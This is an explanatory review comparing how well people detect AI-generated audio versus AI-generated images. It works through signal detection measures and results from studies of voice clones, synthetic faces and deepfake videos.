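# Do people detect AI-generated audio more reliably than AI-generated images?

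## What counts as detecting a fake, and how is it measured?

Synthetic media are sound, images or video that a generative AI model has produced or altered. A deepfake is synthetic media that shows or imitates a person and could pass for a real recording. In a typical detection experiment, volunteers look at or listen to a mix of real and synthetic items and say which are which. The items may be sound, still images, silent video or video with sound, each of which is called a modality.

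The percentages from these experiments don't by themselves show whether people detect fakes better by ear or by eye, because the experiments set different tasks. A listener who scores 70% on one task may be no better at detecting fakes than a viewer who scores 64% on another.

### The kinds of synthetic media

Text-to-speech turns text into spoken audio. King (2026), in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, describes the usual commercial design as a chain of components. A front end determines how the text should sound (so that "£1.99" becomes "one pound ninety nine"), an acoustic model predicts the properties of the speech, and a waveform generator turns that prediction into audio. Classical systems have a small set of fixed voices, which in commercial products are those of professional voice actors.

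A voice clone is synthetic speech that sounds like a particular real person, and the system needs only a sample of that person's voice to produce it. In zero-shot cloning, which King considers the most common approach in current research, the system receives the sample when it generates the speech, and the system itself doesn't change. Voice conversion starts from speech instead of text. Someone says a sentence, and the system generates the same utterance in another person's voice. Closely related models can replace a few words in a genuine recording and leave the rest unchanged.

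Generated faces and scenes are pictures created from scratch rather than edited from a photograph, so a generated face need not belong to a real person. Older generators were mostly generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces images, a second is trained to distinguish them from photographs, and the second's output is used to improve the first. Newer ones are mostly diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture remains, usually guided by a text description.

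A face swap replaces one person's face with another's in an existing picture or video. *Warning* (Mai, Bray and colleagues, 2023) described video fakes as the product of a program that applies image techniques to each frame and then stitches the frames together. That description fit the face-swap videos used in experiments at the time. Lip-synced video keeps real footage of a speaker but regenerates the mouth to match a new soundtrack. In fully generated video, a model produces the whole clip from a text prompt or a still image. It works on many frames at once to keep the movement consistent, and some models also generate the sound.

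Many fakes are only partly fake. A lip-synced clip may show a real face in a real room, with only the mouth area synthetic, and a face-swapped video may have authentic audio. Experimenters normally count an item as fake if any prominent part of it is synthetic, so a viewer can examine the genuine part closely, find nothing wrong with it, and still give the wrong answer.

### Whether it is real, and who it is

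The word "fake" covers two questions. A naturalness judgement is deciding whether a recording or image is real or AI-generated. An identity judgement is deciding whether a voice or face belongs to a particular person. The two questions can have different answers. A human impressionist on the telephone has a natural voice but is not the person the listener has in mind. Someone with motor neurone disease who calls using a clone of their own voice is who they appear to be, although their speech is synthetic.

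Speech engineers have long asked listeners about naturalness and speaker similarity separately. In the listening tests that King describes, people rate how natural a sample sounds, with no reference recording and no definition of "natural". They then rate how similar it sounds to a target speaker, with a genuine recording of that speaker for comparison.

*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) contains the largest set of identity judgements on cloned voices. Tang and Groh played pairs of recordings to 1,290 listeners and asked whether both came from the same speaker. The speakers were 100 American public figures, whose voices were cloned with a commercial text-to-speech system. Listeners answered "same" 59% of the time when a real recording was paired with a clone of the same person, 69% when both recordings were real and came from one speaker on different occasions, and 26% when the recordings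 were of two different speakers. Clones therefore scored ten points below real recordings, which listeners also often failed to match. In 78.4% of all judgements, the listener had not picked the right name for the first speaker from a short list, so most comparisons were in effect between strangers' voices. Tang and Groh point out that a clone can pass for a real recording and still not sound like its target.

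The opposite can also happen: a voice clone can sound like the person it copies and still be recognisable as AI-generated. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024) gave the two questions to separate groups. The typical listener in the identity group took a clone and its source for the same person in 83.3% of pairs. Listeners in the other group, who were asked directly whether clips were AI-generated, recognised 60.8% of clones.

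In this literature, "detection" nearly always means the naturalness judgement. *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026) is an exception. Its viewers watched videos and judged whether the speaker was the person named, which is an identity judgement, so their 80.77% accuracy is not comparable with scores from people who were looking for signs of a machine. Someone answering the telephone has a task closer to the identity judgement, because they want to know whether the caller is their daughter, for example, and may never consider that software might be talking.

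### Accuracy, hits and false alarms

Accuracy is the share of all items that a person classifies correctly. It means little without the chance level, the score that guessing would give. Chance level is 50% when half the items are fake and there are two answers, and it moves when either condition changes. A person who answers "real" to everything, without looking, gets 50% on a set that is half fake and 90% on a set in which one item in ten is fake. (Outside the laboratory, where fraudulent calls are a small share of all calls, this matters a good deal.)

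Two other numbers are more informative. The hit rate is the share of fake items that people call fake, and the false alarm rate is the share of real items that people call fake. A high hit rate alone doesn't show that someone can detect fakes, because a person who calls everything fake will score 100% on both. Detection ability is measured by how far the hit rate exceeds the false alarm rate.

People mistake fakes for real items more often than they mistake real items for fakes. Truth bias is a tendency to answer "real" whatever the item is; *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), a study of deepfake videos, calls it "realness bias". Truth bias lowers both the hit rate and the false alarm rate, so people seem bad at spotting fakes and good at recognising real recordings, but neither result shows how well they can tell the two apart.

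Readers who consult the original papers should check which class each one treats as positive. *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* treats authentic clips as positive, so a "false positive" is a fake that a viewer accepted as genuine, and the recall of 0.88 is the share of genuine clips that viewers accepted. Under the convention used above for hits and false alarms, a false positive would be a genuine clip judged fake, and recall would be the share of fakes detected.

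### Taking the bias out

Signal detection theory separates a person's ability to tell fakes from real recordings and their readiness to answer "fake". *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) explains the model and its calculations. In the model, every recording produces some amount of suspicion in the listener. Fakes produce more on average, but the amounts vary enough that some real recordings seem more suspicious than some fakes. The listener answers "fake" whenever suspicion exceeds a threshold they have chosen, called the criterion.

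Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average suspicion that fakes arouse and the average that real items arouse, in units of the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell-shaped normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A proportion of 50% has a z of 0, about 84% has a z of +1, and about 16% has a z of −1. A d′ of 0 means the person cannot tell fakes from real items. A d′ of 2 is good performance, equivalent to about 84% correct for someone with no bias.

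The location of the threshold has its own measure:

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

When c is 0, the person favours neither answer. A positive c means they want more evidence before saying "fake", so they lean towards "real". A negative c means they lean towards "fake".

In the voice study by Barrington and colleagues, for example, listeners correctly classified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices. The hit rate is 0.608, and the false alarm rate, the share of real voices called fake, is 1 − 0.674 = 0.326. The corresponding z values are 0.274 and −0.451. Subtracting the second from the first gives a d′ of about 0.73, and minus half their sum gives a c of about 0.09. These listeners had a limited ability to tell clones from real voices and almost no bias toward either answer.

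*As Good as a Coin Toss* (Cooke, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) tested people on images, audio and video from generators that predate 2024. Across all media, participants correctly classified 38.8% of the synthetic items (z = −0.285) and 64.6% of the authentic ones. The false alarm rate is therefore 0.354 (z = −0.375), which gives a d′ of about 0.09 and a c of about 0.33. Participants hardly discriminated between real and fake items, and they mostly answered "real". This suggests that they caught fewer fakes than the 50% expected from a coin toss because of that bias, not because the fakes were actively misleading.

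Both results are approximate because they are calculated from group means. For example, a suspicious listener with a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 50% has a d′ of 1.28, and so does a trusting listener with rates of 50% and 10%. Averaging their rates first, to 70% and 30%, gives a d′ of 1.05. Pooling people with different thresholds therefore makes the group look less sensitive than its members are, and the listeners in the voice study did differ widely. The second result is even rougher because the formula assumes two possible answers, while Cooke and colleagues offered four for clips with both picture and sound (all real, only the picture synthetic, only the sound synthetic, or both synthetic). A d′ of 0.09 is still very low after allowing for these errors, but its second decimal place is not meaningful.

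d′ is free of bias only if suspicion follows a normal curve for both real and fake items, with equal spread. Stanislaw and Todorov note that researchers cannot check this from answers of "real" or "fake". They can check it if people instead rate each item on a scale of suspicion. Researchers can also use these ratings to compute the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen fake gets a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen real item. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold for calling an item fake moves from strict to lax.

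Even so, plain accuracy is still the number most readers will see. *Psychophysical Evaluation of Human Performance in Detecting Digital Face Image Manipulations*, a 2022 paper on altered face images, says that few studies analyse their data with d′ and c, even where the procedure calls for them. Newer work sometimes does. For example, *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) reports a d′ of about zero, with a slight bias towards answering "human", for people sorting AI-generated from human-recorded scam audio.

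### Why scores from different tasks do not line up

In some experiments, participants judge one item at a time as real or fake. In others, they get a pair, one real and one fake, and pick the fake. Scores from the two designs aren't comparable, even though guessing gives 50% in both.

In the single-item task, an unbiased person's threshold sits halfway between the two averages, which leaves a margin of d′/2 on either side. In the paired task, the person compares the two items directly, so the margin is the whole distance d′. But both items vary randomly, which raises the noise by a factor of √2 and reduces the effective margin to d′/√2, or about 0.71 d′ compared with 0.5 d′ for single items. The expected scores are Φ(d′/2) for single items and Φ(d′/√2) for pairs, where Φ is the inverse of z and converts a position on the curve to a proportion. With a d′ of 0.73, the same person would be expected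 to score about 64% on single items and about 70% on pairs, with no change in ability. Truth bias doesn't affect the paired score, because nobody can answer "real" to both items. The paired score also equals the AUC, which lets researchers convert between designs.

Mai and colleagues ran both tasks with the same pool of English and Mandarin clips but different listeners for each task. On single clips, listeners had a hit rate of 73.0% and a false alarm rate of 32.2%, which gives a d′ of about 1.07 and a c of about −0.08, a very slight lean towards answering "fake". The table shows the two formulas' predictions at that sensitivity and at the two sensitivities from the worked examples.

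| Group | Approximate d′ | Single items, no bias | Choosing the fake from a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooke and colleagues | 0.09 | 52% | 53% |
| Barrington and colleagues | 0.73 | 64% | 70% |
| Mai and colleagues | 1.07 | 70% | 78% |

The figure of 70% appears twice, for two quite different levels of sensitivity.

Listeners who heard single clips scored 70.35%, and those who heard pairs scored 85.59%, well above the predicted 78%. Part of the excess may come from pooling, which lowers the single-clip d′. The rest probably arose because both clips in a pair contained the same sentence, so listeners could compare them word by word, an advantage the formula doesn't account for. Mai and colleagues call the paired set-up unrealistic, since a person who receives a suspicious message rarely has a genuine recording of the same words.

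Other designs change the baseline in less obvious ways. In *SynthForensics* (2026), viewers saw two videos and could answer that the first, the second, both or neither might be fake. The researchers added the extra options because people default to "real" when unsure, and they wanted to distinguish doubt from seeing no fake. Most pairs contained two synthetic videos, one from an older collection, so 50% is not a meaningful baseline there.

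Even when the question is the same, scores can depend on which samples a test includes. Speech researchers often ask listeners to rate naturalness from 1 to 5, and King warns that the other samples in the test affect these ratings so strongly that nobody should compare them across tests. In some tests, listeners have rated synthetic speech above recorded human speech, which King attributes mostly to careless preparation of the human recordings, such as background noise or a sentence cut clumsily out of a longer recording. In a detection experiment, poor real recordings would raise the false alarm rate and make listeners seem less accurate than they are.

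This kind of variation appears even within a single medium. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reports that measured accuracy on voice clones "varies dramatically from study to study", with a large share of results between 60% and 80%. A twenty-point spread among voice studies alone could easily hide a real difference between audio and images, or create the appearance of one where none exists. It is safer to compare media that the same researchers tested on similar people, with the same question and answer choices.

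## Which do people catch more often when one study tests both?

Few researchers have tested audio and images in the same study, and their results conflict. In two large surveys that used fakes from pre-2024 generators, people were slightly more accurate on audio than on images. In the newest experiment, from June 2026, people were much more accurate on faces than on voices.

### The same people on faces and voices

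*Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) tested the same 172 people on both faces and voices, so the gap it found cannot come from a difference between groups. Each person judged 40 faces and 40 voices, half of them synthetic. Adobe Firefly, a commercial diffusion model, generated the synthetic faces, and the real ones came from Flickr-Faces-HQ, a collection of 70,000 photographs. The real voices were recordings of people reading a standard passage, and the synthetic ones were clones of the same speakers made with an instant cloning tool from the company ElevenLabs. Nobody heard both a speaker and that speaker's clone. Each face stayed on the screen for 2.75 seconds, the average length of the voice clips, and each clip played only once.

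Participants classified 65.5% of the faces correctly and 54.0% of the voices. They recognised about 57% of the synthetic faces and wrongly called 26% of the real ones synthetic. They recognised about 51% of the cloned voices, which was not much higher than the 44% of real voices they wrongly called synthetic. The average d′, a measure of how well people distinguish synthetic from real, was 0.85 for faces and 0.20 for voices. Truth bias, the tendency to judge items real, was stronger for faces and doesn't explain the gap.

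The result holds for faces made with Firefly and voices cloned with ElevenLabs. Ivory and colleagues took both from earlier studies and do not say when the faces and voices were generated. They did not match the two tasks for difficulty. They argue that making the voice task easier would have made it less realistic and would have meant assuming that the two abilities are comparable.

The researchers checked whether the synthetic faces were simply more distinct from real faces than the voice clones were from real voices. They used face-recognition and voice-recognition networks to measure how close each item was to its nearest neighbour in the same class (real or synthetic) and in the opposite class. The synthetic faces were better separated, but an item's separation did not predict how often people classified it correctly. This check is weak because engineers train such networks to tell people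 apart, and a network that does this well may ignore the flaws that a viewer or listener would notice.

People who did well on faces did only slightly better than others on voices. Differences in face scores accounted for about 2% of the variation in voice scores, and Ivory and colleagues conclude that there may be no general ability to detect fakes. The voice scores are too noisy to settle that. Guessing alone would give 40-trial scores a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points, and the actual standard deviation was about 9. Most of the variation in voice scores was therefore luck, which face scores could not have predicted even if both tasks relied on the same skill.

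Listeners were about as confident as viewers, averaging 3.79 for voices and 3.74 for faces on a scale from 1 to 5. With faces, people tended to be more confident when they were right. The AUC, here the probability that a correct answer came with more confidence than a wrong one, was 0.59. With voices, confidence was almost useless as a guide to accuracy. The AUC was 0.48, slightly below chance, though average confidence was a little higher for correct answers than for wrong ones (3.83 against 3.74).

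People also said they used different cues for each medium. Those who relied on skin smoothness were more accurate on faces, and those who listened for breathing were slightly more accurate on voices. Listeners who relied on inflection were more likely to answer "real" but were no more accurate.

In a smaller experiment with video, *Real or Synthetic?* (Klein, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), 36 observers chose between real user-made clips and AI-generated ones. Here too, accuracy was highest when observers had visual cues and lowest when they had only sound. Eye-tracking showed that they noticed unnatural movement more than flaws in texture. The types of fault the researchers identified in the soundtracks did not significantly predict performance. Still images lack movement, so this result doesn't carry over to photographs.

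### Two surveys with older fakes

The evidence for an audio advantage is older. For *A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries*, Frank, Herbert and colleagues (2023) surveyed 3,002 people in the USA, Germany and China between June and September 2022, randomly assigning each to audio, images or text. Participants rated every item from −3 (definitely not human) to +3 (definitely human). Nobody told them that half the items were synthetic. The researchers excluded people who finished unusually fast or slowly or gave every item the same rating, which left 2,609.

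The researchers generated the synthetic speech with Tacotron 2 as the acoustic model and HiFi-GAN as the waveform generator. They generated the synthetic faces with StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network.

| Country | Audio accuracy | Image accuracy | Synthetic audio rated human | Synthetic images rated human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USA | 50.6% | 48.6% | 72.2% | 77.7% |
| Germany | 59.2% | 45.9% | 58.9% | 78.6% |
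| China | 51.7% | 49.9% | 54.9% | 61.2% |

In the USA and China, accuracy was about two percentage points higher on audio than on images. If the three media groups in each country were of roughly equal size, the 95% interval for each of these gaps runs from just above zero to just under four points. The gap in Germany was 13 points, probably because of the German recordings. Frank and colleagues thought that these sounded more "robotic" and noisier than the English and Chinese ones, though this was an informal impression and they could not establish the cause. They point out that the survey's wording was almost identical for all media, so a mistake in the set-up should have affected the German image and text results too. The German participants were not better at detecting fakes in general, since they had the lowest accuracy of the three countries on images.

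Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that images would be the most convincing medium, followed by audio and then text. Images were the most convincing, but audio was the least. They suggest that the speech system had a harder task than GPT-3, the much larger language model that wrote the fake news articles, because it had to reproduce an exact sentence with believable pitch and rhythm.

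They also fitted a statistical model to estimate how good individuals were at catching fakes. Roughly 17% of people could be expected to catch more than half of the synthetic audio, compared with about 1% who could be expected to catch more than half of the synthetic images. Without the German recordings, the audio figure falls to about 11%. People did better with audio in all three countries, but only a small minority could be expected to catch more than half of the fake recordings.

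The selection of items favoured detection of audio over images. The faces came from a set whose makers had already checked the synthetic ones for obvious flaws and paired each with a similar-looking real face, while Frank and colleagues picked the sentences for their synthetic speech at random. A fraudster would presumably discard poor fakes in either medium.

In the other survey, Cooke and colleagues showed 1,276 participants a simulated news feed. They asked participants to scroll at their usual browsing speed, reminded them of this three times, and didn't tell them what share of the items was synthetic. Accuracy was 49.4% for images, 50.7% for silent video, 53.7% for audio and 54.5% for video with sound.

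Much of audio's 4.3-point lead over images comes from the face images. Participants were right about 46.6% of the faces, 49.9% of the food, 51.7% of the animals and 54.7% of the landscapes. Their accuracy on audio was about seven points higher than on faces, less than two points higher than on the other images on average, and a point lower than on landscapes. The face images all came from generative adversarial networks, while some of the others came from diffusion models, but faces were still harder when Cooke and colleagues controlled for the type of model. They suggest that people take in a face as a whole and so overlook local flaws that they might notice in an object.

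The real faces in this survey came from Flickr-Faces-HQ, as did those used by Frank and colleagues and by Ivory and colleagues. Yet accuracy on faces was between 46% and 50% in the two surveys and 65.5% with the Firefly images. Voice accuracy hardly differed, staying between 50% and 54% everywhere outside Germany. The reversal between the older and newer studies therefore comes mostly from the face scores. People found the newer faces easier, so better fakes do not explain the change, but the set-up may have contributed. Before each task, Ivory and colleagues gave participants labelled examples and a few practice trials with feedback, which the surveys did not include.

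### Adding sound to the same video

In the news-feed study, one group of participants saw thirty of the videos muted and another group saw them with sound. Accuracy was 50.7% without sound and 55.9% with sound.

Comparing video with and without sound is cleaner than comparing audio with images, because the pictures are identical. It shows that sound helps people who are already watching, but not that people detect fakes better by hearing than by sight. A viewer with sound can check the voice, the face, and whether the lips match the words. The answer options also differed, because only people who heard the sound had to say which part was synthetic. If Cooke and colleagues counted a fake as missed whenever a viewer chose the wrong part, the true benefit of sound is larger than five points.

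Genuine sound can also make a fake more convincing. Participants correctly classified 49% of clips in which both picture and sound were synthetic, but only 43.4% of those that combined a synthetic picture with an authentic soundtrack. Cooke and colleagues attribute this to the mixed clips having artefacts in one channel instead of two. The answer options may also have contributed, since a viewer who distrusts the whole clip would classify a full fake correctly but a mixed clip incorrectly.

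The researchers suggest that social media platforms stop automatically muting videos with a high risk of deception, such as political clips before an election, because viewers did better with sound than without it. The gain would be modest, since viewers with the sound on still misjudged 44% of the clips.

### Language, age and familiarity

In the news-feed study, audio's lead over images was larger when listeners spoke the language of the clip. The clips were in 13 languages. All the participants were fluent in English, and only 75 were fluent in another language. Accuracy on audio was 55.3% for languages the listener spoke and 52.3% for foreign ones, about six and three points higher than accuracy on images. For video with sound, the corresponding scores were 56.5% and 52.0%.

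Even on silent video, people were more accurate when the speaker used a language they knew (52.0%) than when the language was foreign to them (49.5%). People may be better at judging mouth movements in a language they speak, but the clips in different languages also showed different people and may have differed in quality. Sound improved accuracy on the shared videos whether or not viewers understood the words, and it helped somewhat more when they did.

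Older participants were less accurate on every medium, and the decline was steepest for audio and for video with sound. Younger people did best on video with sound, while older people did worse on it than on any other medium. Cooke and colleagues speculate that hearing loss is the cause, since it is more common than poor sight in old age and fewer people get treatment for it. They did not test anyone's hearing, and age accounted for only 4% of the variation in overall accuracy.

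The 2022 survey found a similar pattern with German recordings. Frank and colleagues estimated that accuracy on them fell from 68.6% in the youngest age group to 51.0% in the oldest, while accuracy on images in Germany fell only from 47.2% to 44.2%. Younger people's better hearing helps only if a fake has an audible flaw, and age made little difference to American and Chinese listeners, who were close to guessing at any age.

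Ivory and colleagues restricted their experiment to people aged 18 to 30 who reported no hearing difficulties, so that hearing loss wouldn't affect the results. These listeners should have done about as well as any, but they scored only 54% on voices. The gap in favour of faces might have been wider with older listeners.

People who said they knew about deepfakes were little better at detecting them. In the news-feed study, people who called themselves highly familiar with deepfakes scored 51.9%, and those who called themselves unfamiliar scored 51.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the 2022 survey, people who said they knew more about deepfakes were more inclined to accept audio as human, whether or not it was, and more inclined to doubt images. People who were generally more trusting of others accepted more of both. These traits affected how readily people answered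 "fake" far more than how well they told fakes from real items, so they had little effect on overall accuracy.

### What the meta-analysis adds

*Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) is a meta-analysis that statistically pools the results of 56 papers, with 86,155 participants in total. The literature searches took place in June and October 2024, so all the fakes predate 2025. Another systematic review, *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection* (Somoray, Miller and Holmes), covers the literature only up to December 2023.

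The preprint of the meta-analysis, *As good as chance*, gives these averages:

| Medium | Results pooled | Average accuracy | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 8 | 62.1% | 38.2% to 83.2% |
| Images | 18 | 53.2% | 42.1% to 64.6% |
| Video | 26 | 57.3% | 47.8% to 66.6% |

Audio has the highest average, but its interval is by far the widest and contains the other two. All three intervals include 50%, so the pooled data don't establish that people beat chance on any of the media.

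Two averages can differ even when their intervals overlap slightly, so an interval for the difference itself is a better test. Audio leads images by 8.9 points. If the published ranges are ordinary 95% intervals from independent sets of results, the interval for that lead runs from about −16 to +34 points. The data are therefore compatible with a very large advantage for audio, no advantage, or a considerable advantage for images.

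Pooling also mixes tasks that are not equally hard. Replacing Mai and colleagues' single-clip score with their score for pairs would raise a simple average of eight audio results by two points, as much as audio's lead over images in the American and Chinese surveys.

The preprint also reports an odds ratio of 0.64 and concludes that people have a 39% chance of detecting a deepfake. The odds of detection are the probability of catching a fake divided by the probability of missing it, so even odds are 1. An odds ratio compares two sets of odds, and it yields a single probability only if one of them is known. Taking even odds as the comparison, the odds of detection are 0.64, and the probability is:

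0.64 / (1 + 0.64) = 0.39

The interval around the odds ratio, 0.52 to 0.79, converts to 34% to 44% in the same way. That whole range is below 50%, yet the average accuracy across all media was 55.5%. The abstract includes both figures but no explanation for the discrepancy.

The figures may differ because Diel and colleagues calculated the odds ratio from the fakes alone, but accuracy from both real and fake items. If half the items were fake, a 39% hit rate and 55.5% overall accuracy would mean that people recognised 72% of the real items, a false alarm rate of 28%. Their d′ would be about 0.3, so they would be weak at telling real from fake and strongly biased towards judging items real. Whether or not this conjecture is right, the 39% is an average over all media, so it doesn't show whether people detect audio better than images.

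### How large is the audio advantage?

These studies tested many people on few fakes. Cooke and colleagues used 30 audio clips, and Frank and colleagues used 30 in each language, half of them real. Suppose, for illustration, that the share of people who classify an item correctly has a standard deviation of 15 points from item to item. The choice of items alone would then make the measured 4.3-point gap between audio and images in the news-feed study uncertain by about six points in either direction, however many people took part.

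On the same assumption, the 11.5-point lead for faces in the experiment by Ivory and colleagues would also be uncertain by about six points. Faces would probably still lead with a new selection of faces and voices from the same generators. A different face generator or cloning tool could change the lead, since the experiment included only one of each.

Leaving out the German recordings, people in the older surveys scored two to four percentage points higher on audio than on images, or one extra correct answer in every 25 to 50 items. The direction is fairly consistent, but the gap is small enough that it could come from which fakes the researchers chose. With Firefly faces and ElevenLabs voice clones, people did better on the faces, and that lead was nearly three times as large as the lead for audio in the news-feed study.

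## How well can listeners tell a cloned voice from a real one?

In experiments on speech alone, listeners' scores range from about 80% to no better than guessing. The high scores come from tests of older voice generators. Listeners do much worse with clones from ElevenLabs, whose tool Ivory and colleagues used, and they seem to do worst when the real speaker and the clone are both reading aloud.

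### Listening tests with older generators

In *Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes*, Müller, Pizzi and Williams (2021) ran an online game in which players judged one clip at a time as real or fake. After each round, the game showed them the correct answer and an AI detector's result. The 472 players completed 14,912 rounds. Half the clips were real, and the fakes came from 13 systems in ASVspoof 2019, a collection that engineers use to test detectors. Some of these systems were crude, and players recognized clips from one of them as fake more than 99% of the time. They were right about only 50–60% of the clips from two advanced text-to-speech systems.

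Later papers, including one by Barrington and colleagues, quote the game's result as 80%. Players started at 67% and reached 80% only after about ten rounds of feedback. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), a follow-up with newer systems, gives their score over all rounds as 72.8%. Both the 80% and the 72.8% depend on how the game chose its fakes, because it played the convincing systems more often. Under its formula, a system that fooled half the players came up about 13 times as often as one that fooled 1% of them.

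Mai and colleagues made the fakes for their 2023 study with VITS, a text-to-speech system, rather than by cloning voices from short samples. They used versions that developers had trained on a large set of recordings of one woman speaking English and another speaking Mandarin. The 529 participants did about equally well in the two languages. Half of them first heard five clips identified as fake, which raised their scores by just under four points on a scale that weighted each answer by the listener's confidence. Replaying a clip more often didn't help.

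Mai and colleagues also averaged the ratings that different people gave the same clip. Individual listeners who had heard no examples had an AUC of 0.74, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The averaged ratings had an AUC of 0.96. Most clips therefore contained audible evidence, but each listener missed or misread some of it, and averaging largely cancelled out these errors. The averaged ratings were almost as accurate as an automatic detector trained on the same voices and the same generator, which made no errors. Detectors trained on other recordings did far worse than individual listeners, with an AUC of 0.25, which means they tended to rate real clips as more suspicious than fakes.

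In *Better Be Computer or I'm Dumb*, Warren, Tucker and colleagues (2024) gave each of 1,212 Americans 20 clips from one of three public collections. Overall accuracy was 73%, but it ranged from 65% on WaveFake, in which every clip has the same female voice, to 81% on FakeAVCeleb, which contains celebrity voices cloned with a single older tool. Accuracy on the third collection, ASVspoof 2021, was 71%.

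Warren and colleagues had three people judge each clip and took the majority verdict. The majority was right about 77% to 97% of the real clips, depending on the collection, but only 62% to 76% of the fakes. These listeners therefore leaned towards "human", whereas those in the study by Mai and colleagues leaned very slightly towards "fake". The instructions may have contributed to this difference, since Mai and colleagues told people about deepfakes beforehand, while Warren and colleagues avoided the word and asked whether each voice was human or computer-generated.

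As Barrington and colleagues point out, none of these three studies used state-of-the-art commercial voices.

### Clones of 220 ordinary speakers

Barrington and colleagues started with recordings of 220 Americans who each answered 32 prompts, reading from a script for some and improvising for others. They gave ElevenLabs' instant cloning tool each speaker's first two recordings as a sample and used it to generate the other answers from transcripts. Listeners heard clips averaging 5.4 seconds.

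In the identity study, 304 people heard pairs of clips and judged whether the speaker was the same, without being told that some voices were synthetic. The typical listener answered "same" for 83.3% of pairs containing a clone and its source, 100% of pairs containing two real recordings of one speaker, and only 11.1% of pairs containing two similar-sounding strangers. The high figure for clones therefore doesn't come from a habit of answering "same".

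The other 300 people judged single clips as real or AI-generated, after hearing two labelled examples of each. As a group they identified 60.8% of the clones, but about one in five people identified half or fewer.

Listeners were more accurate on longer clips and, other things being equal, about seven points more accurate on improvised speech than on scripted speech. Improvised answers also tended to be longer, so Barrington and colleagues played 25 new clips to 30 new listeners to separate the two effects. Median accuracy was 56.7% on scripted clips, 76.7% on improvised ones, and 83.3% on clips in which the speaker read a question aloud and then answered it. Length and improvisation still overlapped too much in this small set for the researchers to say which mattered.

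The advantage of improvised speech may come mainly from the real recordings. To clone an improvised answer, the researchers transcribed it with speech-recognition software and gave the transcript to the cloning tool. Such software often leaves out "um" and false starts, so the clone may have delivered a fluent version of an answer that the real speaker had stumbled through. Listeners never misjudged six of the clips in the main study. All six were real recordings, five of them improvised, with hesitations, mouth clicks and background noise. Typing the hesitations into the script could make a clone more convincing.

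### The cues listeners use

Warren and colleagues asked people after every clip whether anything they heard had affected their decision, and sorted about 21,000 usable answers into categories. The most common category was prosody, which covers pitch, rhythm and emotion, at 22%. Speaking style, including accent and word choice, made up 18%. More than a third of the answers were general impressions that the voice sounded robotic or human.

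Several listeners wrongly thought that a computer could not produce an English or Irish accent, or imitate a speech disorder. Many took breathing as proof of a human speaker, and some took laughter or background talk as proof. When listeners mentioned breathing or similar signs of life in a fake clip, they were wrong more often than right. They did best when they noticed odd speed, mistakes in the sentence or poor sound quality.

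The same pattern appeared for fakes that people described as "natural" or "human", but this is less informative because those descriptions restate the verdict without explaining it. Someone who gives "it sounded human" as a reason has almost certainly answered "human", which is wrong for any fake.

Listeners gave much the same reasons whether they were right or wrong. In Mai and colleagues' study, people mentioned pauses, tone and intonation both when they correctly accepted a real clip and when they wrongly rejected one. English speakers mentioned breathing more often, while Mandarin speakers wrote more about rhythm and fluency. In Barrington and colleagues' study, listeners asked how they had recognised AI voices most often named inflection, followed by accent. Across that study and the identity study, people mentioned background noise 79 times, but the researchers found no sign that noise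 levels affected performance.

Intonation can help listeners identify a cloned voice when the generator handles it badly. In *Finding the Human Voice in AI* (2025), Bakkouche, McGhee and colleagues asked people to rate the naturalness of human speech and of clones from three systems. Listeners rated clones from two openly available systems, StyleTTS-2 and XTTS-v2, as less natural than human speech, along with speech whose pitch had been artificially flattened. They rated the ElevenLabs clones about as natural as human speech. A listener who expects flat intonation from a machine will therefore detect clones from some systems but miss those from better ones. This may be why people who relied on inflection in the experiment by Ivory and colleagues were no more accurate than others.

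### Clones against cleaned-up human speech

Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, compared two kinds of ElevenLabs voice with the same 40 human speakers reading sentences from a standard passage. The software generated 40 generic voices to match a requested gender, age and accent. The other 40 were clones of the human speakers, each based on about four minutes of recordings. No speaker read the same sentence as their clone.

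Each of the three experiments had 50 British listeners. They rated how real each voice sounded from 0 to 100, then went through the voices again and labeled each one "human" or "AI-generated". The fakes were generic voices in the first experiment, clones in the second, and both in the third.

| Fakes in the experiment | Human voices called human | Generic voices called human | Clones called human |
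|---|---|---|---|
| Generic voices only | 81% | 41% | – |
| Clones only | 62% | – | 58% |
| Both kinds | 72% | 39% | 70% |

Listeners could tell generic voices from human ones fairly well, with an average d′ of 1.30 in the first experiment. For clones, d′ was 0.10 in the second experiment, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and 0.13 in the third. (The paper also gives a d′ of 2.93 for generic voices in the third experiment, but this is inconsistent with the percentages of 72% and 39%, which imply a value of about 0.9.) The realness ratings followed the same pattern. In the first experiment, generic voices averaged 44.7 and human voices 64.0. In the second, clones averaged 56.6 and human voices 57.6.

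Lavan and colleagues found no hyperrealism effect for either kind of voice. In this effect, which other researchers had found with faces, people judge AI-generated items to be real more often than real ones. Some individual clones got higher realness ratings than the people they copied, and others got much lower ones, but each voice was represented by a single sentence.

The researchers removed breaths, background noise and silences from all the recordings, human and synthetic. They also regenerated any synthetic clip with an obvious fault, reasoning that someone trying to deceive people would discard it too. This justifies selecting good fakes, but not removing breaths from real speech, because listeners would hear them in a real call. The cleaning may have taken away cues that would have helped listeners recognise the human voices.

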